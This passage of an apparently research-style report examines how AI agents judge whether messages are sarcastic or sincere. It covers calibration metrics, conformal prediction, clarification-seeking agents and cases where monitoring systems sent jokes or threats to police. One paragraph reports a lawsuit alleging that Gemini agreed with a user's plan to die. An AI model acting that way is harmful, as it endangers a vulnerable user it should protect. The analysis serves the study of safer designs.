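A second agent that gave every message 0.6 would have a perfect ECE of 0, because six of the ten messages were sarcastic. But its estimates wouldn't help separate the sarcastic messages from the sincere ones. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than the first agent's. A third measure, AUROC, depends only on ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sarcastic message gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen sincere one, with ties counting as half. The first agent scores 0.71 and the second 0.5, the same as guessing.

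The first agent's estimates are too high, so its designers could recalibrate it by replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4. On these messages, that would reduce the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.20. The agent would be no better at telling sarcasm from sincerity, but it might act differently. Peter's losses set the threshold for calling the police at 85%. If the agent overestimated the probability that he was sincere by the same amount, it would call the police at its original estimate of 90% but ask at the corrected 80%.

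Ten messages are far too few for a correction like this. If one more of the first five had been sincere, the ECE would have been 0.25 instead of 0.15.

### How well calibrated models are

In the study that included the sentences about Olga, Tao and colleagues also measured the calibration of 80 models on difficult exam questions. They compared three sources of confidence: the probabilities a model gave to the words of its answer, the confidence it stated as a number, and the hedges in its answer, which a second model converted into a number. The hedges gave the best calibration and ranking. GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, while the less accurate Qwen3-235B gave more reliable estimates. Models that reasoned before answering made fewer highly overconfident predictions.

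There seems to be no comparable measurement for sarcasm. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, came close with RoBERTa, an older model trained to judge whether tweets were positive or negative. Its average confidence was 0.74 on sarcastic tweets and 0.77 on the rest. The difference is statistically clear but too small to be very useful. Given one tweet of each kind, the model would be less confident about the sarcastic one only about 55% of the time. Shroff couldn't calculate an ECE because the labels recorded whether a tweet was sarcastic, not whether it was positive or negative. *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (2025) similarly found that most of the models it tested, which read images as well as text, were less confident when they predicted sarcasm than when they predicted its absence.

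### When readers disagree

ECE assumes that every reading is either right or wrong. That works if the sender can explain what "Nice haircut" meant, but many datasets instead treat the majority view of several readers as the correct answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues that ECE does not apply to such data when people inherently disagree.

Suppose readers split 60 to 40 on each of 100 messages, and the majority always sees sarcasm. An agent that gave every message a 60% chance of being sarcastic would match the readers exactly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.40 because the majority label is always "sarcastic". An agent that gave every message a 100% chance would have an ECE of 0, so designers who relied on ECE would teach their agent to ignore the 40% of readers who didn't see sarcasm. The paper proposes comparing a model's probabilities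 with the spread of human judgements on each message.

That spread can differ from the probability that the sender was sarcastic. If 60% of readers see sarcasm in "Nice haircut", the chance that the sender intended it could be 20% or 90%. An agent that checks its user's drafts should therefore predict the spread, but one that carries out instructions needs to estimate what the sender meant.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes Learning with Disagreements, a competition in which 15 teams tried to predict how people would label texts. Two of its four datasets concern sarcasm and irony. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus has 7,036 replies to imagined situations, which people rated from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely). In one situation, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi", which four people rated 1, 3, 1 and 2. The other dataset, MultiPICo,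 has 18,778 replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, and readers marked each as ironic or not.

Teams could predict the spread of answers, each reader's own answer, or both. The table shows the errors of some systems, so lower numbers are better.

| System | Sarcasm, spread | Irony, spread | Sarcasm, each reader | Irony, each reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 0.156 | 0.289 |
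| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 0.172 | 0.300 |
| McMaster | 0.803 | 0.439 | 0.213 | 0.311 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.228 | 0.319 |
| Always the most frequent answer | 1.170 | 0.518 | 0.239 | 0.316 |
| Random | 1.543 | 0.687 | 0.352 | 0.499 |

The first column gives the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the real ones. Opt-ICL was off by about three-quarters of a point. The second column gives the Manhattan distance, which adds the errors in the shares of readers who answered "ironic" and "not ironic". These two errors are always equal, so Opt-ICL's 0.422 means that it misjudged the share who saw irony by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the most frequent answer. Some of that error is unavoidable, because only about five people judged each reply and another five might have divided differently.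 The third column gives the average error as a fraction of the rating scale, and the fourth gives the share of individual answers that the system got wrong.

Opt-ICL came first overall, although a system called PromotionGo tied with it at predicting the spread of irony answers. Predicting individual readers' answers was harder. Opt-ICL mispredicted 28.9% of their irony answers, against 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent answer, and no other team clearly beat that rule.

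Opt-ICL is a language model that predicts a reader's next answer using as many of their earlier answers as possible. The earlier answers improved its results a great deal, while information such as age and gender made almost no difference. An agent with years of someone's messages might benefit in the same way. But every reader in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well a system would do with a new contact. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites other work in which language models generally predicted human disagreement poorly.

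### Answering only when confident

Selective prediction means giving an answer only when confidence reaches a chosen level. If the first agent treated all ten messages as sarcastic, it would be correct on six of them (60%). If it answered only when its confidence was 0.9, it would be correct on four of the five messages it answered (80%), but would leave the other five to someone else.

Shroff tried this on 5,000 Yelp reviews. Withholding the 14% of judgements with confidence below 0.6 raised accuracy on the rest from 82.2% to 88.9%. Only 41.3% of the withheld judgements were right, so the model's confidence helped identify its errors. Even so, about 480 of its roughly 890 mistakes were not withheld. Shroff also chose the 0.6 threshold using the same reviews, which may exaggerate the gain.

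### Keeping more than one reading

Conformal prediction keeps a set of possible readings instead of one. It builds the set to contain the right reading at a rate the designer fixes in advance. The usual method has four steps.

1. Collect *n* messages whose senders have confirmed what they meant.
2. For each, subtract from 1 the probability that the agent gave to the right reading. A high result means that the agent would have been surprised by the truth.
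3. Sort these scores from low to high and take the one in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate the designer will accept.
4. For each new message, keep every reading whose probability is at least 1 minus that score.

The ten messages above give scores of 0.1 (four times), 0.4 (twice), 0.6 (three times) and 0.9 (once). For a success rate of 80%, the position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, and the ninth score is 0.6. The agent should therefore keep every reading with a probability of at least 0.4. If it gives sarcasm a probability of 0.9, it keeps only "sarcastic" and can act. If it gives sarcasm 0.6, it also keeps "sincere", so it should ask. For a success rate of 90%, the agent would have to use the tenth score, 0.9, so it would keep every reading with a probability of at least 0.1 and ask about all ten messages.

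This method works even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated, because a worse agent keeps more readings and asks more often. But the success rate covers all messages, including those the agent asks about. Suppose the agent asks about half of the messages and keeps every possible reading of those, so the right one is always in the set. It can then be wrong about 40% of the messages it acts on and still have an overall success rate of 80%.

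The method can also miss rare emergencies. If only one in 1,000 messages like Peter's is sincere, an agent that always kept only "joke" would include the right reading 99.9% of the time but miss everyone in danger. Designers could require a 95% success rate for sincere messages alone, but the formula then needs at least 19 confirmed sincere messages before it can exclude any reading. At one in 1,000, finding 19 would take about 19,000 messages.

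### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to help robots that plan with language models decide when to ask a person what to do. For example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model proposes four actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps the options whose probability is above a cut-off based on 400 earlier scenarios. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

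In a real office kitchen, with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method based on the model's uncalibrated probabilities needed help in 81% of trials to do equally well. Without help, the robot chose the right plan 62% of the time. Across all experiments, KnowNo reduced requests for help by 10–24%. When Ren and colleagues tried the older GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options regardless of their content, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

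A companion chatbot that asked about two jokes in three would be exhausting, though that rate may be tolerable for kitchen tasks. KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that people answer truthfully and correctly. Someone choosing between bowls has no reason to lie, but a person who writes "I'm fine" to hide distress does. The fifth option would still be useful for messages, because it lets an agent give some probability to a reading it hasn't thought of.

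Other researchers have since extended the idea. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) cites several robot planners that use conformal prediction to decide when to go ahead, seek help or escalate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes versions for open-ended text. One keeps generating answers until the set is likely to contain an acceptable one, and another removes doubtful claims from a long reply. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) uses the idea to decide when a model should decline to answer.

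### When speakers or settings change

Conformal prediction works only if new messages and the messages used to set the cut-off are random samples from the same source. Suppose 90% of the original messages came from close friends and 10% from colleagues, and the agent's set of likely readings contained the right one for 95% of the friends' messages but only 45% of the colleagues'. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%, which is the target. If the user then connects the agent to a work account that receives only colleagues' messages, the rate falls to 45%, and the agent's output would not show the drop.

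People also change how they write. A group of friends may start joking more drily, or stop joking near an agent that keeps asking what they mean. A new model release can also make an existing cut-off wrong. Gole and Miranskyy (2025) found in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* that a model's performance at detecting sarcasm could rise or fall with each release.

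Some versions of conformal prediction are designed for changing conditions, but they generally need some information about what has changed. An agent reading its first message from a new friend has no such information, so it should be more willing to ask or do nothing.

### Choosing what to ask

One way to choose a question is by how much uncertainty the answer is likely to remove. Entropy, *H*, measures uncertainty in bits. It is −1 times the sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over the possible readings. If Dan is equally likely to be joking or serious, *H* is 1 bit. The expected information gain of a question is

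Gain = *H* before asking − the average *H* after each possible answer.

The agent gains the full bit by asking "Shall I cancel the bookings now?", provided Dan answers honestly. Asking "Which airline are you flying with?" wouldn't help it tell whether he was joking, because his answer would be the same either way.

Calculating this for every question and every possible answer is too slow for most agents. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead trained a small model to ask good questions on another agent's behalf. Its reward was how much the user's answer raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal, or zero if it asked nothing. The simulated user revealed details only in response to specific, relevant questions, so the model got no reward for vague ones.

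Deng and colleagues tested it with five agents handling simulated shop and airline requests. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. The gain is small, about two more of the 115 shop tasks and three more of the 50 airline tasks. An untrained model more than four times the size asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%. For one agent, success rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. Giving that agent all the information at the start raised success only to 18%, so most of its failures had causes other than missing information.

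Information gain also doesn't depend on the stakes. If there is a 10% chance that Dan is serious, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits whether his bookings cost £5 or £5,000. Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method accounts for that difference, so it is a better guide to whether a question is worth asking.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, changed only the agents' instructions, telling them to report two numbers: their confidence that the next action would help, and how much the user had left unspecified, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (critical details). If the second number was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask the user for clarification. With a single confidence score, a low value could mean either that the task is hard or that the request is vague.

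Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which had missing details. The table shows average F1 scores for deciding when to ask, which fall both when an agent fails to ask a needed question and when it asks an unnecessary one. The second baseline also kept earlier confidence scores in the agent's memory.

| Method | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
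| One confidence score | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One score, kept in memory | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Two separate scores | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Separating the scores improved the household result by 73% over the first baseline and 36% over the second. But an agent that asked about every task would score about 0.67, because it would catch all the vague requests and half of its questions would be necessary. The new method roughly matched that score on household tasks and did much worse on shopping tasks.

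The extra instructions also slightly reduced the agents' overall success rate, from 28.6% to 27.0%, and the agents remained overconfident. GPT-5.1's ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, so its confidence estimates were far too unreliable to compare with a threshold such as Peter's 85%.

An agent that reads jokes would need a third score, for the chance that the sender didn't mean what they wrote. Dan's message about the trip is complete and easy to carry out, so both of Matsnev's scores could be reassuring even if Dan was joking.

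### Whether unsure models ask

Like Bila and colleagues with their block game, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask when they are uncertain. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, they showed models three grids of coloured squares and a description of one grid, such as "Middle square is dark purple". They first had each model choose a grid five times and used the share of matching answers as a measure of its confidence. Then they told the model to ask a question if it was uncertain.

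GPT-5 mini chose correctly 91% of the time, with an average confidence of 99%. It asked about 13% of the items, which were harder ones. In the first round, it had been right only 71% of the time on those items, but its confidence had still averaged 96%. Counting repeated answers would therefore have given little warning of its mistakes.

Qwen2.5-VL 72B asked questions about 24% of the items, but not consistently about the ones that were difficult for it. Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. When a person replied to the questions, the model's accuracy on those items fell from 78% to 74%. A 7B version almost never asked questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that models asked more questions when their estimates were more spread out, but that this spread only weakly predicted their mistakes.

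### Improving the reading itself

Better calibration helps an agent recognize when to doubt a reading, but it doesn't make the reading more accurate. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, tried to improve readings by training models to consider what a speaker could have said instead. For example, a guest who had enjoyed dinner would probably praise the food, so "What lovely plates" suggests she didn't enjoy it.

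The PragReST method needs no human labels. A model writes its own pragmatic questions and answers, then discards the half it judges least reliable. It answers the remaining questions again, with instructions to compare the speaker's words with what the speaker could have said instead. The researchers train the model on the good answers with those instructions removed, so that it learns to make the comparison unprompted. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model judges correct.

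The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-14B. The first two tests use questions by Hu and colleagues and by Ruis and colleagues. The third covers expressions that stand for something related, as when a waiter calls a customer "the ham sandwich".

| Test | Before | Same training without comparisons | PragReST | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Indirect yes-or-no answers | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
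| Expressions standing for something else | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The average gain was 5.50 percentage points, and 5.37 for the smaller Qwen3-8B. About 3 of the 5.5 points came from the training in general, and the rest from comparing alternatives. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed little.

PragReST cut literal errors on the short stories from 30 to 15, but did not reduce errors in which the model inferred something the context didn't support. A model can easily generate something else the guest might have said without checking whether she had any reason to be polite. Park and colleagues also didn't measure whether the trained model was less confident when it was more likely to be wrong.

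Prompting takes fewer resources than training, but its benefits are less certain. Gao and colleagues cite a method called pragmatic metacognitive prompting, which has a model consider the implied meaning and then reflect on its analysis. According to the title of the paper that introduced it, the method improves sarcasm detection. Since Gao and colleagues' emotion prompt made a model worse at recognising sincerity, any such prompt should pass a test on sincere messages before an agent uses it.

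According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Don't you get it?!* (2026), Gole and Miranskyy used Reddit comments whose writers had marked sarcasm with the tag "/s". A Llama model trained specifically to detect sarcasm reached 83% accuracy, the same as a panel of five people, while a GPT model without this training reached about 70%. But the trained models became worse at everything else, so Miranskyy suggests running one alongside a general chatbot to flag sarcastic messages.

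The warnings would often be wrong in conversations between friends, where about 8% of remarks are sarcastic, compared with half the comments in the test. If the detector were 83% accurate on both sarcastic and non-sarcastic remarks, only about 30% of its warnings would be right. The chatbot should treat a warning as a reason to reconsider its reading and not act on the warning alone.

### Tests on personal messages

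None of these studies tested its method on private messages between people who know each other. KnowNo was tested on tasks involving bowls and recycling, the two methods for agents were tested on shopping, household tasks and flights, and Ali and colleagues used coloured grids. The LeWiDi data come closest, but the irony examples are public posts and the sarcasm examples are replies to imaginary people. PragReST's questions are about invented characters.

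Selective and conformal prediction would be the easiest methods to try on real chats, because neither requires retraining the model. To check that an agent's "90%" is accurate to within about 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 140 messages that the agent had read with 90% confidence and whose senders had explained what they meant. Researchers could find that many jokes in a few busy group chats.

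The same check would be much harder for messages like Peter's. If one in 1,000 were sincere, researchers would need to collect more than 100,000 messages to find enough sincere ones, even if the agent recognised every sincere one. The high confidence an agent would need before calling the police is therefore also the hardest to verify.

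## Jokes read as threats or self-harm by deployed monitoring systems

Schools and technology companies already pass personal messages to the police, usually without publishing evidence of how often they read those messages correctly. Few of their systems are language agents. Typically, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags a message, and people such as company reviewers, school staff, police officers or judges decide what happens next. These cases therefore can't be used to measure how well a language agent would read a joke, but they show what can happen once a system marks a message as dangerous. An agent that could send reports would set off the same chain of events.

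### Alerts from school accounts

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of violence or self-harm. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes the case of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee in August 2023. Classmates chatting with her through her school email account teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's."

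The message triggered the school's software, and police arrested her before the morning was over. She spent the night in a cell. According to a lawsuit by her parents, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and didn't let her parents talk to her until the next day. The court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

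Her mother called the remark wrong and stupid, but said the context showed it was not a threat. The earlier messages support her mother's reading. The girl's friends had just called her Mexican, so her remark, though offensive, extended their joke to the group they had put her in.

Recognising the joke might not have helped her, because a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against them to the police immediately. Such a rule gives no weight to the harm of a false alarm (*F* = 0), so the threshold *F* / (*F* + *M*) falls to zero. It also leaves schools little time to ask a student what she meant.

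Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that the school system had not used the product as intended. He said it is meant to find early warning signs so that adults can step in before a problem reaches the police, and he wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment". Flagging a message and arresting its author are separate decisions, but a company that sells alerts to schools under a zero-tolerance law can predict that some alerts will reach the police.

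For the same investigation, the Associated Press used a public records request to obtain data on more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle had flagged to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months, or about four a day. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". District officials said they later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

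Most alerts triggered by homework don't involve jokes. A student who writes an essay about depression is discussing the subject, not necessarily herself. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which is suing a Texas school district for its monitoring records, cites cases in which software flagged students for visiting websites with the text of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*. The play contains a lot of suicidal language, which a student visiting the site is reading rather than expressing.

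If about a third of alerts deserve attention, then with the losses in Peter's table, an alert would justify a gentle question but fall far short of justifying a call to the police. Not all of that third were emergencies. School officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If that meant 40, all within those ten months, about 3% of the alerts would have been emergencies. The figures also exclude messages Gaggle didn't flag, so we can't tell from them how many students in trouble it missed.

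Monitoring software can also catch words that nobody sent. A student journalist in West Palm Beach, Florida, learned that two students had typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed's monitoring software caught it anyway, and by her account someone took the pair away about five minutes later. Deleting a message is a way of taking it back, so an unsent message is weaker evidence of intent than a sent one, though the two students may have been serious. In an email to Teen Vogue, which the Knight First Amendment Institute reproduces, Lightspeed's chief of staff wrote that the product combines AI with trained human specialists to reduce false alerts, and that its AI looks for signs of distress and potential harm, not for bad words or flirting.

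Schools also punish jokes that no software has flagged. ProPublica describes a 16-year-old in Tennessee who privately shared a video he had made with AI, which a friend then forwarded to others. His school acknowledged that he had intended it as a private joke, but he still faced expulsion and a charge of threatening mass violence. Reading the joke more accurately would not have changed the outcome, because the school already understood it.

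### A Snapchat message to three people

On 29 January 2025, a 22-year-old student teacher in Washington, Illinois, was chatting online with friends while observing a class when a pupil closed her laptop, which disconnected her. According to a school email quoted by WJBC, a local broadcaster, she logged back in, told her friends what had happened and asked whether she should "shoot" the pupil. Sheriff's deputies arrested her at the school.

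The school's email attributed the alert to the social media site itself, so no friend had reported her. Edison (2026) writes in *Student Teacher Sent a Private Snapchat Complaining About Her Workday* that Snapchat's automated system flagged the message and reported it to the FBI, which alerted the sheriff's office, all within about an hour. The only recipients were her boyfriend and two roommates. Edison's account appeared on a gadget-review site 18 months after the event, so its details are less certain than the arrest. Edison calls the flag entirely automated, but a Snapchat employee may still have read the message before the company reported it.

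Edison describes body-camera footage in which the student-teacher called the message "a joke" and admitted that it was stupid. WAND's *Illinois student-teacher allegedly commented about shooting student* reports that deputies interviewed her and concluded that she had written it out of "exasperation", intended no harm and posed no threat to the school. She was still booked for disorderly conduct, spent a night in jail and lost her placement. WJBC's search of court records at the time did not show whether prosecutors had charged her, but Edison reports that they never filed formal charges.

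Her friends presumably understood her without asking, because they knew her and she had just told them about the laptop. Snapchat's system was in the position of the eavesdropper that Pinker and colleagues describe, with her words but little of the shared background. The deputies quickly reached the right reading by asking her, but they did so in person, at her workplace, after the alarm had gone out. Asking causes little disruption only if it happens before steps like these.

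Lurye describes a similar case in Florida that she heard about from a lawyer. A teenage girl joked about school shootings on a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested the girl at school within hours.

### A conversation with Claude

In September 2026, deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a woman over messages she had written to Claude. The Next Web's *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police* (2026) bases its account on the arrest report. On 26 September she allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and the next day that she had got a new gun. Systems at Anthropic, which makes Claude, flagged the statements and sent them to human reviewers because of their severity. The reviewers then reported them to law enforcement. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations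 Are Private?* (2026) adds that the second message allegedly mentioned a "last chance", and that Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled the conversation.

Court records list a felony charge, filed on 30 September, under a Florida law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The court set her arraignment, where she would answer the charge, for 2 November. The charge is an accusation and doesn't establish what she meant.

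According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary". She may have been venting without expecting anyone to read it, but people also write sincere things in diaries. Nothing public shows she was joking. If she did write that she had got a new gun, a reviewer had good reason to take the earlier message more seriously.

Whether anyone else could see the messages matters in law, because the statute covers threats made in a way that lets another person view them (Thubron, 2026, *Florida woman used Claude as a diary*). It also matters for interpreting the messages. People who write to friends or colleagues have reason to mark a joke so that their readers understand it. Someone who believes that only software will see her words has much less reason to do so, so a stranger who reviews them later can't treat the lack of a smiley as evidence that she was serious.

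Anthropic's published rules set two standards for disclosure. BeauHD (2026), in *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement*, quotes a Tom's Hardware article that compares them. The privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. A separate report on government requests defines emergencies more narrowly, as danger of death or serious physical injury. A plan to burn down an empty barn could meet the first standard but not the second. The report lists no emergency requests from law enforcement in the second half of 2025, but it doesn't count cases that Anthropic reports on its own initiative.

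### Alarming chats that nobody reported

Companies have also seen alarming messages and not reported them to anyone outside. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five students at her former school, before dying by suicide. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which cites the police.

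About eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had detected her ChatGPT account and people had then reviewed it, the company wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for doing so.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. They interpreted the chats differently, and according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, some took them as a sign of real danger.

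Accounts differ on who made the decision. Fortune (2026) attributes it to the group of employees, and The Decoder to management. In a lawsuit filed on 21 September 2026, British Columbia alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled them. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school had sued earlier that month, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

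If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company took her messages seriously enough to ban her, and the outcome depended on its threshold for telling the police. Imminence was a poor test for this case, because a reviewer who had understood her perfectly in June could still have followed the rule and not reported an attack eight months away. Under a rule based on probability and harm, a later attack would count as much as one planned for that evening, though it might also leave more time to investigate.

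OpenAI has since changed its position. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* quotes an OpenAI representative who wrote that the company would refer the banned account to law enforcement if it discovered it today. The shooter's second account also suggests that a ban alone is a weak response, because a determined person may still find a way to use the service. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a national threshold for reporting. That would at least stop companies from choosing which losses to risk when they bear few of those losses themselves.

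Outsiders can't judge the original decision because they can't read the chats, which might look like a plan or like violent fiction. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports the province's claim that a single phone call to the police could have prevented the tragedy. That also depends on what the police would have found and done.

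Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes another lawsuit, unconnected with Tumbler Ridge, that alleges a similar failure. The plaintiff, whose stalker used ChatGPT, says OpenAI flagged his account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and deactivated it, and that a human safety team reviewed it the next day. She says the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting, but that OpenAI warned none of them.

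OpenAI reports some users to law enforcement. In a Florida case from August 2026, it gave federal agents two months of messages in which a man allegedly described plans to attack his ex-girlfriend, and the agents passed them to the local sheriff's office. The Daily Wire, quoting the Palm Beach Post, reports that a deputy distinguished the messages from "vague emotional outbursts" and saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning in them. The deputy had only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

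Even so, two months of messages are much better evidence than one message on Snapchat. Suppose someone who is joking or venting is half as likely as a serious person to write each further message of this kind. Ten such messages would then multiply the odds that the writer is serious by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The true figure would be lower, because messages from one person are not independent, and someone writing a violent novel could produce hundreds. But a long record lets a reader check whether the plans become more detailed and whether they match what the person is doing elsewhere, which a single message can't show. In this case the man had allegedly also been harassing the woman, and she had blocked him.

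### When the concern is self-harm

An alert about self-harm can lead to hospital instead of jail. Lurye reports that the safety programme in Polk County, Florida, a school district of more than 100,000 students, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation for people who pose a risk to themselves or others.

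That is about one alert in seven, but the share of alerts that were right could be higher or lower. A hospitalisation shows that somebody judged the student to be at risk, possibly wrongly, and some of the other students may have been in real distress and got help in another way. The figure also can't be compared with the one from Lawrence. Lawrence had more than twice as many alerts in ten months as Polk County's safety programme had in four years, and the two may have counted different things.

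A false alarm can do serious harm. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, said that a very high number of children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. A system's designers might underestimate this harm because the alert leads to medical care. For a teenager who was exaggerating about her homework, such an examination is more like Peter's visit from the police than a gentle question.

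A court case over a man's death shows that the opposite error can be hard to avoid. He had talked at length with Gemini, Google's chatbot, which allegedly agreed with his plan to die. According to Court Watch, Google said in a motion to dismiss the case that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line several times, including during one of their final interactions. Google also said that when Gemini once tried to end the conversation for his safety, he replied that it had misinterpreted him. The judge had not ruled on the motion when Court Watch published its report.

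Peter could truthfully have given the same answer. A denial is therefore evidence that the person is safe, but not very strong evidence. Suppose an agent puts the chance of real danger at 50%, everyone who is safe says so, and 30% of people in danger say so too. After a denial, the chance of danger is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15 / 0.65 = 23%.

That is less than half the original figure but still far too high for the agent to drop the matter. Under Peter's table it should keep asking, though the user may repeat the same denial. An option between asking again and calling the police would be useful, such as alerting someone the user has chosen in advance, as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature does.

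Cases like these show that a test of models on self-harm language needs exaggerations such as "Kill me now!!" to measure false alarms. To measure misses, it also needs sincere messages in mild or joking words, and conversations in which a person at risk takes back an earlier remark. As with irony, a test made up only of real cases would reward a model that always raised the alarm. The labels used to measure misses would have to come from the senders, or from clinicians who had spoken to them, and the results would have to account for how rare sincere messages are.

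### Why the known cases give no error rate

Counting the publicly known wrongful arrests and missed warnings is not a reliable way to tell which error is more common, because each kind becomes public only under certain conditions, which differ between the two.

| | The person was dangerous | The person was not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The company told the police | Police may prevent the attack, which makes the threat look empty | The public may hear of it if police make an arrest |
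| The company told nobody | The public may hear of it if the person attacks and the earlier flag comes to light | Almost nobody ever hears of it |

The number of arrests over jokes reported in the press doesn't show how often a company's alerts are mistaken. Suppose a company made 300 reports in a year, and the press covered three arrests over jokes that followed from them. If those three reports were the only mistaken ones, 1% of the company's reports were false alarms. The press coverage would be the same if 150 reports, or 50%, were mistaken and the press learned of only one in fifty.

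A single miss is just as ambiguous. Suppose that failing to report a future attacker is 1,000 times as bad as sending the police to someone harmless. A company should then report any user whose chance of attacking is above about 0.1%. If OpenAI's reviewers saw 20 accounts that were as alarming as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's, and one of those users went on to attack, the chance was 5% and the company should have reported all 20. If they saw 10,000 such accounts and one user went on to attack, the chance was 0.01% and, by the same threshold, the company should have reported none. Outsiders can't tell which case applies without knowing how many similar accounts there were.

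Successful reports are the hardest to count, because an arrest may prevent the attack that would have shown the person was serious. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, says the report about the ex-girlfriend "plausibly prevented harm", which is about as much as anyone can claim. Educators say that school monitoring has saved lives, but the Associated Press, cited by the Knight Institute, found no independent research confirming that it works.

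Court outcomes don't prove whether a remark was a sincere threat or a joke. The Tennessee girl received eight weeks of house arrest for a remark that her mother says was no threat, while the student teacher faced no formal charges for one that sounded at least as threatening out of context. Those outcomes depended on state law and on the people who handled each case.

Companies could publish some of the missing numbers, such as how many messages their systems flag, how many their reviewers dismiss, how many they report and what the police find. The companies that monitor schools mostly keep these figures private, and the Lawrence data became public only because journalists requested the district's records. It would be harder for companies to measure how often they miss real cases, because they would have to investigate the people they decided not to report, many of whom were only joking.

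## Design studies and product rules for acting on messages

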